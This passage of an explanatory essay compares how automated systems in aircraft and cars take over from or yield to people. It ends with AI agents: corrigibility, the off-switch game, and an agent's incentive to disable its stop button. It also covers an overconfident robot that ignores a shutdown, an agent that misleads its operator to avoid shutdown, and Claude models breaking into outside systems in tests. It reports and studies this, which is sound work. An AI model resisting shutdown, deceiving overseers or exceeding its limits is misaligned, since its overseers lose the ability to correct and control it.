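To judge how late was too late, testers used available reaction time, which is how much longer the recovery could have waited without a crash. Distance from the ground was a poor measure because the same height can be ample in a shallow descent and fatal in a steep dive. Test crews aimed at mountains with at least four seconds of available reaction time, then worked down through three and two seconds to 1.5. According to Shapiro, the final programme flew 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. That record alone is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in 560.

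The Air Force nearly abandoned the project because of incomplete accident data. It halted work in the 1990s, and in 2003 Pete Mapes, a military doctor and pilot, found that the data behind that decision left out the number of hours flown. After adding the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all.

One of the pilots it saved was a student who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g in 2016. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The system rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up. By Lockheed Martin's account, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and added to the pull-up himself. Pilots can override the system at any time, and it returns control as soon as the aircraft is on a safe path.

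Published totals of pilots saved differ. The laboratory counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Both pilot counts exceed the 10 lives that the Air Force once expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service. The Air Force also claims three F-22 saves, which would bring Lockheed Martin's total to 16 pilots, but EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that Lockheed Martin accepts only one, which would make it 14. In one of the disputed cases, the pilot heard the system's warning and pulled up without the system taking control.

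Taiwan and Israel, whose F-16s lack such a system, are now seeking to add one. After an F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan wrote to a senior US general to ask for faster installation, and the United States released new flight control software for testing in July, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reports that Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system that will take over its F-16s when a crash is imminent, even if the pilot is unconscious.

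### Autoland and the landing in Colorado

Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot within seconds, but Garmin's Autoland, for private and business aircraft, can keep control for the rest of the flight. It chooses an airport, flies there, talks to air traffic control in a synthetic voice, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), it also starts automatically if the pilot has not touched anything for a certain time or if the cabin loses pressure.

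Autoland's first real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers landed itself near Denver. During the flight, Autoland repeatedly broadcast "pilot incapacitation". The FAA said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control (Sweeney and Ali, 2025, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*). Many people concluded that the system had rescued an unconscious crew.

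The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and that both pilots immediately put on oxygen masks. Autoland then engaged automatically. According to the company, the pilots decided to leave it on because they were in cloud and icing over mountains and did not know what had caused the pressure loss. The company said they monitored the system and were ready to take over. The Air Current, an aviation news service, noted soon afterwards that the pilots themselves had not spoken publicly.

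Autoland thus began the landing by seizing control, but the landing became closer to delegation because the two pilots chose not to switch the system off. King Air magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* confirms that a pilot can do so at any time. The operator cited the regulation that makes the pilot in command the final authority.

However, the pilots had to use all of Autoland's functions or none. According to The Air Current, one of the pilots said over the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and another voice added that they would have to cancel Autoland to change it. The tower treated the aircraft as having no radio and closed the airport to other traffic. Autoland also cannot break off a landing and go around, a limitation that the flight manual's supplement did not mention. Garmin had thought little about what a conscious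 pilot would want. It had worried more about frightened passengers, and designed the touchscreen to keep their hands away from the controls and the autopilot disconnect button.

That assumption also affected how reliable Autoland had to be. Airliners that land themselves in fog need two or three copies of key equipment, and requiring the same of Autoland would have made it too expensive for small aircraft. Garmin argued for lower requirements because an aircraft without a working pilot is likely to crash anyway, and the FAA and its European counterpart broadly agreed.

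The argument does not apply to a healthy crew, as some invented figures show. Suppose Autoland lands safely 99 times in 100. If the passengers of an unconscious pilot would otherwise survive 5 times in 100, the system greatly improves their chances. But if a capable crew in the same conditions would land safely 9,999 times in 10,000, leaving the system on makes a crash a hundred times more likely. The Colorado crew, with masks on and ice outside, may have been somewhere between incapacitated and fully capable. The manual limits Autoland to emergencies that result from pilot incapacitation. The FAA opened an investigation.

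In Casey and Casey's *He Says, She Says*, two instructors who train King Air pilots disagree about the decision. Joe Casey argues that the flight did not need saving. In his experience, drawn from thousands of training exercises, the pilots who handle a loss of pressure best take the controls and fly, while the worst start pressing buttons, often the wrong ones. He worries that the landing will teach others to press buttons too. Deanna Casey defends the crew's decision as a proper use of their authority, though she would probably have taken over herself. She expects future training to steer pilots towards switching the system off, because a crew causes less disruption when it can choose its own runway and explain itself by radio.

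According to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026), more than 2,500 aircraft now carry Autoland, and the Colorado landing is still its only recorded activation in an emergency. One success is very little evidence of how reliable it will be. Autoland also has not yet landed an aircraft in service with an incapacitated pilot, the situation Garmin designed it for.

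### Automatic emergency braking

The data on cars are much better, because rear-end crashes are common. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) classes automatic emergency braking as traded control that the car can start by itself. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, compared crash rates for the same car models with and without automatic emergency braking.

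| Equipment | Fall in crashes in which the car hits another from behind | Fall in such crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 27% | 20% |
| Warning and automatic braking | 50% | 56% |

The pattern fits the warning-versus-action model, in which warnings don't help drivers who fail to respond. The benefit also seems to be growing. A 2025 study by a partnership of carmakers and the US government found a reduction of 46% for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023. The reduction in crashes with pedestrians was only 9%.

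These figures cover crashes in which the equipped car hits something. They leave out crashes in which the car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind, and the evidence on those is poor. In 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of braking without cause, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. That is about one complaint for every 6,100 cars. But most drivers never complain to a regulator, and nobody knows how many miles the cars had driven, so the figure has the same defect that Mapes found in the fighter data. The rate can also change suddenly. In 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after a software update made some of them brake for no reason.

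### What the rules let drivers switch off

In April 2024, NHTSA issued a standard, FMVSS 127, that requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks from September 2029. As issued, it requires them to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to brake for pedestrians at up to 45 mph. To limit false braking, it includes one test in which the car drives over a steel plate and another in which it drives between two parked cars. The system may add no more than 0.25 g of braking in either test. Passing both rules out two known causes of false braking but does not show how often it happens on real roads.

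The standard prohibits carmakers from fitting a control whose only purpose is to turn emergency braking off, except on police vehicles. A control with another purpose, such as a towing mode, may turn it off as a side effect. The main US carmakers' association challenged the standard in court in January 2025. The association had warned that cars built to meet the standard would brake much earlier than drivers expect and cause rear-end collisions.

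The United Nations rule on emergency braking, Regulation 152, allows an off switch, but turning the system off must take at least two deliberate actions, and it comes back on the next time the car starts. The rule also requires a way for the driver to interrupt the braking as it happens, for example by pressing the accelerator hard. The US standard does not require this. The UN rule therefore protects the driver's ability to override the braking in the moment, when the driver may have seen something the car has not. It makes turning the system off in advance harder because the driver cannot yet take account of the emergency.

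Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on a motorway. Since 2023 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h. The driver can override the system by braking harder than it is, or by steering with more than a set force, which is high enough to prevent accidental overrides. But the regulation lets the system weaken or ignore any driver input that it predicts would cause an imminent collision. The system may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed.

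Those clauses allow, but do not require, designs that block the driver's inputs or refuse to hand back control, the two forms of seizure that contradict what the driver is doing. They apply when the driver has handed the driving to the car. A person who has been reading and grabs the wheel in alarm may know less about the traffic than the car does. But if the car's sensors are wrong, the driver can no longer correct the error when it matters most, as happened to the Qantas captain.

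When the car needs the driver, it must alert them to take over. If nobody responds, it waits at least ten seconds, unless the danger is too urgent, then slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. The driver can take over at any point before it stops. After such a stop, the system cannot start again until somebody restarts the car, a safeguard against automatic resumption that MCAS lacked.

### What the accepted takeovers have in common

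| System | When it acts | How the person can stop it | When control returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus limits | At the edge of the flight envelope | Only by turning off computers | When the command is back within limits |
| Auto GCAS | When a recovery can wait no longer | Pilot override | Once the aircraft is on a safe path |
| Autoland | When someone presses the button, the pilot is inactive or the cabin loses pressure | Switching it off | After landing, unless the pilot cancels it |
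| Emergency braking | Just before a collision | Under UN rules, by a clear action such as hard acceleration | When the braking ends |

An easy override helps, but the A320's long service shows that it is not essential. The takeover doesn't have to be brief either, since buyers of Autoland accept one that lasts for the rest of the flight. All four systems have a narrow purpose that the person nearly always shares. Hardly any pilot wants to stall or hit a hillside, and hardly any driver wants to hit the car in front. In the terms used for associates, these systems overrule people's actions to serve their intentions.

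Emergency systems also stay out of the way when there is no emergency. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Auto GCAS developers soon concluded that it had to be "nuisance free". Drivers' habits support that conclusion. Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked nearly a thousand cars at dealers' service departments and found that drivers had left front crash prevention on in 93% of them, but had left on systems that warn about drifting out of a lane or steer the car back in only about half. Lane systems intervene far more often, sometimes against a driver who is crossing the line on purpose.

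A narrow purpose makes it easier to define in advance when the machine may act, and so to give it meaningful permission. Autoland has the widest purpose of the four, because it must choose where to land, which weather to fly through and what to tell the tower. Competent pilots can reasonably disagree with the machine on each of these choices. Autoland's is also the only takeover described here that both instructors would probably have chosen to end.

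## How the principles conflict and which gives way

Override, following the human's lead and not seizing control are logically independent, so a system can satisfy or break any one of them regardless of whether it satisfies the other two. The table below shows which principles seven kinds of system satisfy. It uses the weak reading of following the human's lead, in which the machine may take initiative as long as it serves a goal the person has set. For not seizing control, it uses the strong reading, which requires the person's consent at the moment the machine takes control.

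| System | Can the person stop it once it has started? | Does the person set the goal? | Does it act only with consent at that moment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fire-and-forget weapon, which guides itself to a target the operator chose | No, nobody can recall it | Yes | Yes |
| Planner that chooses the next goal and waits for approval | Yes | No | Yes |
| Soft steering protection | Yes, by pushing harder | Yes, the driver wants to avoid a crash | No, it resists the wheel unasked |
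| Planner that chooses the next goal and acts unless vetoed | Yes | No | No, silence is not consent |
| Hard steering protection | No | Yes | No |
| Weapon that picks its own targets after launch and has no recall | No | No | Yes, the operator chose to launch it |

A system that failed all three tests would take over unasked, choose its own goal and ignore every attempt to stop it.

Satisfying one principle does not guarantee the others. An off switch, for example, does not stop an automated planner from choosing the goals. Cruise control can satisfy all three principles in ordinary use. Conflicts arise when the person is unprepared, mistaken or unconscious, or when two people disagree.

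### Unready, mistaken and unconscious operators

An immediate override can hand control to someone who is not ready for it. If a driver travelling at 130 km/h looks up from a book, grabs the wheel and needs five seconds to understand the traffic, the car will cover about 180 metres before the driver knows what is around it. The driver wants to avoid a crash, but the machine may be unable to both release the wheel as commanded and prevent one.

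The international rules for automated lane keeping let override give way here, but only while the danger lasts. That is reasonable if an unready driver is a greater risk than the machine. On Qantas Flight 72 the machine was the greater risk, because the captain reacted at once and the computers were acting on false data.

Designers can reduce this conflict by separating two commands that a disconnect button combines, "stop doing that" and "give me control". The automation can then stop immediately but hand over control in stages, as the person shows that they are ready. This works better for a robot arm than for an aircraft, because only the arm can freeze in place during the handover.

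When a person gives a mistaken order, following the human's lead conflicts with that person's own interests. The machine can prompt the person to check the order, but it must carry the order out once the person confirms it, unless people have approved an exception for that danger in advance, as they have for automatic braking. As a result, the machine will carry out some orders that its own data show to be dangerous.

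The rule against seizing control is weakest when the operator is unconscious. The operator cannot lead, consent or override, so preventing the machine from taking over protects nobody's authority. But incapacity is hard to detect. Autoland and automated lane keeping both treat a lack of response as a sign of it, and the Colorado landing showed that a silent crew may be fully conscious. A mistaken takeover does less harm if the person can cancel it, so a designer who relaxes the rule against seizing control has more reason to keep the override.

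### Überlingen: a controller against a machine

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany after an air traffic controller and an automated system, TCAS, gave one crew opposite instructions. TCAS is an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and instructs pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. When both aircraft carry it, their units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

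*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders and radio recordings. The aircraft were a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 carrying cargo and two pilots.

| Seconds to collision | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | TCAS announces nearby traffic | TCAS announces nearby traffic |
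| 43 | Orders the Tupolev to descend | | |
| 36 | | The crew start to descend. TCAS: "climb" | TCAS: "descend" |
| 34 | | | The captain switches off the autopilot and descends |
| 33 | | The copilot points out the instruction to climb. The pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | Repeats the order | | |
| 22 | | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | Does not hear the Boeing's report | | The crew report a TCAS descent |
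| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb". The copilot objects again | |
| 0 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The controller was working alone at two workstations. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert, which would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by telephone.

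According to the BFU, the controller's first order came too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, but would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. TCAS had issued two compatible instructions, and the danger arose because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS.

The written rules did not settle which should prevail. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, left pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a traffic conflict. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction. The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle make the final decision, but argued that in this situation they have no better basis for it than TCAS.

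Pilots also have reason to give up their discretion because the two crews must coordinate. A descent is safe only if the other aircraft does not descend too, and neither crew can see what the other has decided. If each crew independently follows TCAS 95 times in 100, both will follow it in only about 90 of 100 encounters. A pilot who departs from the instruction, even for a sensible reason, can make it dangerous for the other crew to follow theirs.

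TCAS could reverse its instructions only under strict conditions. For instance, the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and at least four seconds had to remain. The software had these limits because frequent reversals would have damaged pilots' trust in it. With both aircraft descending, the conditions were never met.

BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even against a controller's order, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and that they never manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS instruction. ICAO now agrees that TCAS takes priority over the controller, according to the aviation site Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. The pilots still fly the manoeuvre, so TCAS directs them without taking control of the aircraft.

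Crews do not always follow this priority. In an incident that Swiss investigators reported on in 2013, one crew followed TCAS at first, then obeyed the controller instead. The two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

### Germanwings: an operator who means harm

Everyone involved at Überlingen wanted to avoid a collision, but on 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 deliberately flew an Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The French accident investigation agency BEA's *Final Report* (2016) found that he had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, which nobody had reported to his employer or the authorities.

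The captain left the cockpit while the aircraft was cruising at 38,000 feet. About half a minute later, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, its lowest setting. The descent took ten minutes. A ground-proximity warning sounded for the last 25 seconds, but the system could not intervene.

By the usual tests, the automation met all three principles. The co-pilot, who was at the controls, could override it, the automation pursued the goal he had set, and it never took control. The captain had legal authority over the flight as pilot in command, but he could not get back into the cockpit, so the co-pilot controlled what the aircraft did.

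The cockpit door's rules treated silence from inside as possible incapacity, but a refusal as a valid decision. Someone outside could enter an emergency code, which sounded a buzzer in the cockpit. If nobody inside responded within 15 seconds, the door unlocked for five seconds. If a pilot inside moved a switch to "lock", the door stayed shut and the keypad stopped working for five minutes. The pilot could renew the lock at any time.

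Regulators required reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they assumed the threat would come from the cabin. The rules for locking and opening the doors work when a hijacker is outside or the pilot inside is unconscious, but they also let a pilot who intends to crash keep everyone else out.

BEA considered several alternatives, including fingerprint access for the crew, a key that a pilot would take when leaving, and a secure area with a lavatory. It concluded that each would weaken security or add cost for little or no security benefit. Because it judged an attack from the cabin to be the greater threat, it did not recommend changing the doors.

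Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines consider keeping at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. The second person could open the door, and their presence might deter a suicidal pilot. But the BEA noted that the rule could create a security risk by letting another person into the cockpit, and that suicide remained possible with two pilots present. On an EgyptAir flight in 1999, the captain returned to the cockpit and tried to raise the nose while the relief co-pilot kept trying to lower it. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic and 217 people died.

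An EASA task force recommended in July 2015 that airlines keep the two-person rule and review it after a year. In 2016 EASA relaxed the rule, letting each airline decide based on its own assessment of the risks. The task force saw more room for change in medical checks than in cockpit doors. It recommended psychological evaluation of all airline pilots before they enter service, random drug and alcohol testing, and support programmes for pilots.

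These measures try to keep dangerous people away from the controls but leave the pilots' power over the aircraft unchanged. Automatic ground avoidance would help against a malicious pilot only if the pilot could not switch it off, but then an honest pilot could not switch it off either when its sensors failed. Requiring two people to agree before switching it off would reduce the danger from a malicious pilot, but it would slow an honest crew in an emergency and fail when one of them was out of the cockpit.

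### Three ways to settle a conflict

| Method | How it decides | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | The higher rule always prevails | TCAS outranks the controller | Everyone can know the answer in advance | It ignores how much is at stake under the lower rule |
| Thresholds on time and confidence | Authority moves when a measurement crosses a limit | The cockpit door unlocks after 15 seconds of silence | It responds to circumstances and is easy to test | Nearly identical cases can get opposite answers |
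| Cost-based switching | Authority goes wherever the expected total cost is lowest | A simulated drone, described below | It weighs all the factors together | Somebody has to put a number on each factor |

Strict ranking suits TCAS because two crews who cannot confer must reach compatible decisions within seconds. It works less well when no system can fully satisfy the top rule. The fighter collision-avoidance system, for example, ranks doing no harm above preventing crashes. Every automatic recovery carries some risk, so the system would never have acted if its designers had taken that ranking literally. They had to set a threshold for acceptable risk instead.

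A confidence threshold reflects a judgement about how bad each kind of error would be, as does a person's decision to override. If a crash is 19 times as bad as a false intervention, and acting would prevent the crash, the machine should act whenever it puts the probability of a real emergency above 5%. If the two are equally bad, the probability must exceed 50%. A time threshold avoids some false interventions, because the machine can wait as long as the person still has time to act. But neither threshold accounts for the difficulties of switching control, such as having to work out what a machine has been doing.

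### Two models of switching authority

Two papers published in August 2026 include that cost. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) model a person and a machine that share one objective and take turns controlling a system. The model's state consists of the system's physical condition, such as a drone's height and speed, and who currently has control.

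At each step, the person and the machine can each do nothing or act to change who has control. The model assigns each step a running cost for errors and effort, which depends on who is in control. Acting to change control adds a cost *h* for the person, representing mental effort and the shift of attention, and a similar cost *a* for the machine.

| Who has control now | Who acts to change it | Who has control next |
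|---|---|---|
| Person | Only one of them | Person |
| Person | Both | Machine |
| Machine | Only the machine | Machine |
| Machine | Only the person | Person with probability *p*, otherwise the machine |
| Machine | Both | Person |

The machine can never seize control from the person and gains authority only by mutual agreement. The person can take that authority back without the machine's agreement, though the attempt may not succeed.

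Banik and Hovakimyan describe *p* as the person's propensity to override, meaning how likely they are to use their authority when the machine has not offered to hand over control. In their companion paper, *Flip-Team* (2026), *p* is instead the probability that an attempted override succeeds, which a slow interface, for example, may reduce below 1. The equations are the same, but an inattentive operator needs an alert, while an override that often fails needs a better design.

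Let *V*<sub>H</sub> be the expected future cost if the person has control next, and *V*<sub>A</sub> the expected future cost if the machine does. When the machine is in control, three options are worth comparing:

- Leave the machine in control: *V*<sub>A</sub>
- The person tries to override: *p* × *V*<sub>H</sub> + (1 − *p*) × *V*<sub>A</sub> + *h*
- Both agree to hand control to the person: *V*<sub>H</sub> + *h* + *a*

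Suppose the future cost is 2.0 under the machine and 1.4 under the person, and that switching costs *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2.

| Option | Cost if *p* = 0.3 | Cost if *p* = 0.7 | Cost if *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the machine in control | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| The person tries to override | 2.12 | 1.88 | 1.76 |
| Both agree to hand over | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

If an override is unlikely to happen or succeed, the machine should offer to hand over. At the two higher values of *p*, the person should override without waiting for an offer. In these cases, an override has a lower cost than an agreed handover only because it does not include the machine's switching cost. A real override might have a higher cost than an agreed handover, as it did for the Nagoya captain, who took over a badly trimmed aircraft.

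The same calculation determines when the person should give up control. Both parties should agree to a handover only when the machine's future cost is lower than the person's by at least *h* + *a*, which is 0.5 here.

Both papers reduce these comparisons to thresholds and derive a critical value of *p* equal to *h* ÷ (*h* + *a*), or 0.6 in this example. Below this value, an override by the person alone never has the lowest cost. But the published thresholds omit the direct comparison between an agreed handover and leaving the machine in control, so following them below the critical value can lead to the wrong action. If the future cost under the person were 1.6 instead of 1.4 and *p* were 0.3, following the thresholds would lead to a handover with a cost of 2.1, although leaving the machine in control would have a cost of 2.0.

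Banik and Hovakimyan tested their method on a simulated drone descending to a target height over three seconds. The human was also simulated, as a controller that corrected errors faster but at greater cost. Over 1,000 runs, the average cost was 40.5 with their switching method, 43.2 with the human always in control and 45.6 with the machine always in control. Switching therefore reduced the average cost by about 6% and 11%, not the 35% and 47% given in the paper's conclusion.

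A simple threshold rule, which gave the human control whenever the drone was too far from its target state, did worst, at 55.3. The rule did not account for switching costs or the chance that an override would fail. But the test included only one threshold, so it is weak evidence against threshold rules in general.

In the companion paper's simulation of a car keeping to its lane, optimal switching reduced an upper bound on cost by nearly 19% compared with leaving the machine in control throughout, but by only about 1% compared with leaving the human in control throughout.

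The models assume that the person and the machine have the same interests and agree about the costs, so both always accept a handover that lowers the total cost. The models don't represent cases like the Germanwings co-pilot, or the Tupolev crew at Überlingen, who had to choose between a controller's order and a machine's. They also give human authority no value beyond its effect on cost. A designer who believes that only a person may decide to fire a weapon would have to assign an infinite cost to handing over that decision, which amounts to strict ranking.

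The models also treat *p* as known. Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating it by dividing the number of overrides by the number of steps at which the machine was in control and did not offer to hand over. An operator who would not intervene can therefore get the same estimate as one who has had no reason to. Someone supervising a machine that works perfectly will score close to zero, even if they would react at once to a fault.

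High scores are also ambiguous. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that a person who consistently scores above the critical range may be intervening too much and could learn to trust the machine more. The Lion Air crew would also have scored high, but they kept trimming against MCAS until the last minute of the flight because it was wrongly pushing the nose down.

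## The principles applied to AI agents

In most of the systems described so far, a person who reached the right control in time could stop the machine, because the machine had no goal that depended on staying on. MCAS undid the pilots' commands only because a false sensor reading kept triggering it. An AI agent is harder to stop. It is a program, usually running on a large language model, that takes a task in ordinary language and carries it out by writing code, running commands and using websites.

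An agent chooses its own steps, so a person who approves the task also approves steps that nobody has listed. The Army's helicopter associate, by contrast, could divide work only in ways that its pilots had approved before takeoff.

Agents also act faster than people can follow. Suppose an agent takes an action every two seconds, and its supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice a mistake, understand it and press stop. The agent will take 15 more actions in that time, and a hundred agents making the same mistake will take 1,500.

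One researcher quoted in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) said that people cannot realistically monitor so much activity without more AI. After Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside computer systems during tests, the company searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for similar cases, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. One person spending five minutes on each would have needed about 380 years of full-time work. But AI reviewers miss things too, and an earlier AI-run search had overlooked a set of transcripts that included a fourth break-in.

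An agent may also have a reason to avoid being stopped, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Suppose it scores 100 points for finishing a task and none if it is shut down first, and there is a 10% chance that the operator will shut it down. Its expected score is 90 points. If it can disable the stop control for a penalty of 1 point, its expected score rises to 99.

### Corrigibility

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford University gave this problem its usual name in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced. Soares et al. (2015), in *Corrigibility*, use the word corrigible for a system that goes along with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though by default it would have an incentive to resist. They imagine an agent with a shutdown button and look for a goal that meets these conditions:

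1. The agent shuts down safely when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. Any subsystems it creates, and any later versions of itself, also obey the button.
5. Otherwise it does its normal work.

The second and third conditions are hard to satisfy together. In the example above, the designers could remove the agent's reason to disable the button by awarding 120 points for being shut down. The agent would then earn more points by getting itself shut down, perhaps by alarming its operator. An award of exactly 100 would make it indifferent to being shut down, but then it would have no reason to keep the button working. The right figure also changes whenever the task becomes easier or harder.

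Soares et al. analysed several proposals and found none that met all their conditions. A decade later, Hudson (2025) wrote in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the literature still did not specify goals that were both corrigible and competitive with ordinary ones. He proposed a way to convert goals into corrigible versions. Hudson also pointed out that the problem can begin during training. An agent that has only partly learned the intended goal may already have an incentive to avoid further changes to its current goal, since it will usually achieve that goal better by keeping it.

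The definition goes further than the three principles in some respects and stops short of them in others.

| Principle | What corrigibility adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The machine must have no incentive to keep people from using the override | Whether people notice in time that they need it |
| Following the human's lead | People can change the machine's goals as well as its actions | How the machine should interpret an unclear instruction |
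| Not seizing control | The machine must not resist correction, and its subsystems must not either | What it may do before anyone tries to correct it |

The last and largest gap is that an agent that stops instantly on command could still go far beyond its task before anyone gives the command. Corrigibility therefore has to be paired with a separate rule about scope.

The principle of not seizing control also covers a subtler way of escaping it: influencing the person who holds the switch. MIRI's *Corrigibility in AI systems* describes corrigible agents as having no incentive to manipulate or deceive their operators. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) likewise describe corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without improperly influencing the overseer. They define a version called shutdown instructability and prove that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves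 human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. An agent that used a misleading progress report to dissuade its operator from shutting it down would fail this standard, even if the shutdown button worked.

### The off-switch game

Soares et al. looked for a goal that would make an agent accept shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) proposed in *The Off-Switch Game* that uncertainty could have this effect. In their game, a robot considering an action can take it, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

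The robot's only objective is to give the human what the human wants, but it is unsure what that is. Let *U* be the action's value to the human, and let being switched off be worth 0. The robot compares three expected values:

- Act at once: the average of *U*
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for a human who never errs: the average of *U* when *U* is positive and 0 when it is negative

Waiting is never worse than the other two, because the human allows every good action and blocks every bad one. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

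Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A human who never errs would raise this to 0.8 × 10 = 8 by blocking the action when it is worth −20.

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice in a fraction *e* of cases, whether the action is good or bad, the value of waiting is

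0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

Waiting is worth more than acting, which is worth 4, only if the error rate *e* is below one third. With an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 6.8, so the robot gains 2.8 by leaving the off switch under human control. At 50%, waiting is worth only 2, and the robot does better by acting.

The value of waiting also depends on the kind of error the human makes. A human who approves everything lets through the bad actions along with the good ones, so waiting is worth 8 − 4 = 4, the same as acting at once. Habitual consent therefore adds nothing in this model. If the human blocks everything, waiting is worth 0.

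### When deference stops paying

The robot has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident. In the table, the payoffs stay the same and only the probability that the action is good changes.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Waiting pays only if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2.0% |
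| 100% | 10.0 | Never pays |

A robot that is completely certain of what the human wants gains nothing by deferring to a human, even a perfect one, and loses if the human is imperfect. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also notes that a very uncertain robot has a strong incentive to defer but is too inefficient to be useful. Developers would have to keep the robot's uncertainty within a narrow range, even as it learns more about the human's wishes with every task.

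Less deference is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified, but dangerous if the robot is overconfident. Suppose it estimates a 99% chance that the action is good, the true chance is 80%, and the human errs 10% of the time. By the robot's estimate, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting about 8.9, so it acts. In reality, acting is worth 4 and waiting 6.8. The robot's mistake about what the human wants also removes its reason to let the human correct that mistake.

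Pressing the switch may not stop an overconfident robot either. A robot that starts out 80% confident that its action is good should treat an attempt to stop it as strong evidence against the action. By Bayes' rule, its confidence falls to 31% and the expected value falls to about −11, so it has good reason to stop. The overconfident robot's confidence falls only from 99% to 92%. Its expected value is still +7.5, so it has a reason to treat the human's decision as a slip and carry on.

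A more basic objection is that the robot may not have the goal the game assumes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which reworks the game for humans of limited rationality, lists among the game's assumptions that the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. Developers do not know how to guarantee that. An agent rewarded in training for finishing tasks may care about finishing them, and then its uncertainty about what people want gives it no reason to stop.

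The game also leaves out the time and attention that questions take. If *c* is the value of the time and attention the human spends on each question, waiting is better only when 4 − 12*e* is greater than *c*. An agent that takes thousands of small steps cannot ask about each of them, so somebody has to decide which steps require a question. Developers have begun to write rules for this.

### Rules for current models

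On 14 September 2026 Microsoft's AI division published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. The draft is the most explicit commitment to human control and also the least tested. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) gives the code's guiding idea as "people matter more than AI". Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026) reports that the code's single overriding objective is for humans to keep meaningful control, and that it prohibits models from trying to evade human oversight.

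THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing the task. The draft requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The last requirement adds a rule about scope, which corrigibility lacks. Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the code. It plans to revise the draft after a public consultation and use the new version to guide development from 2027.

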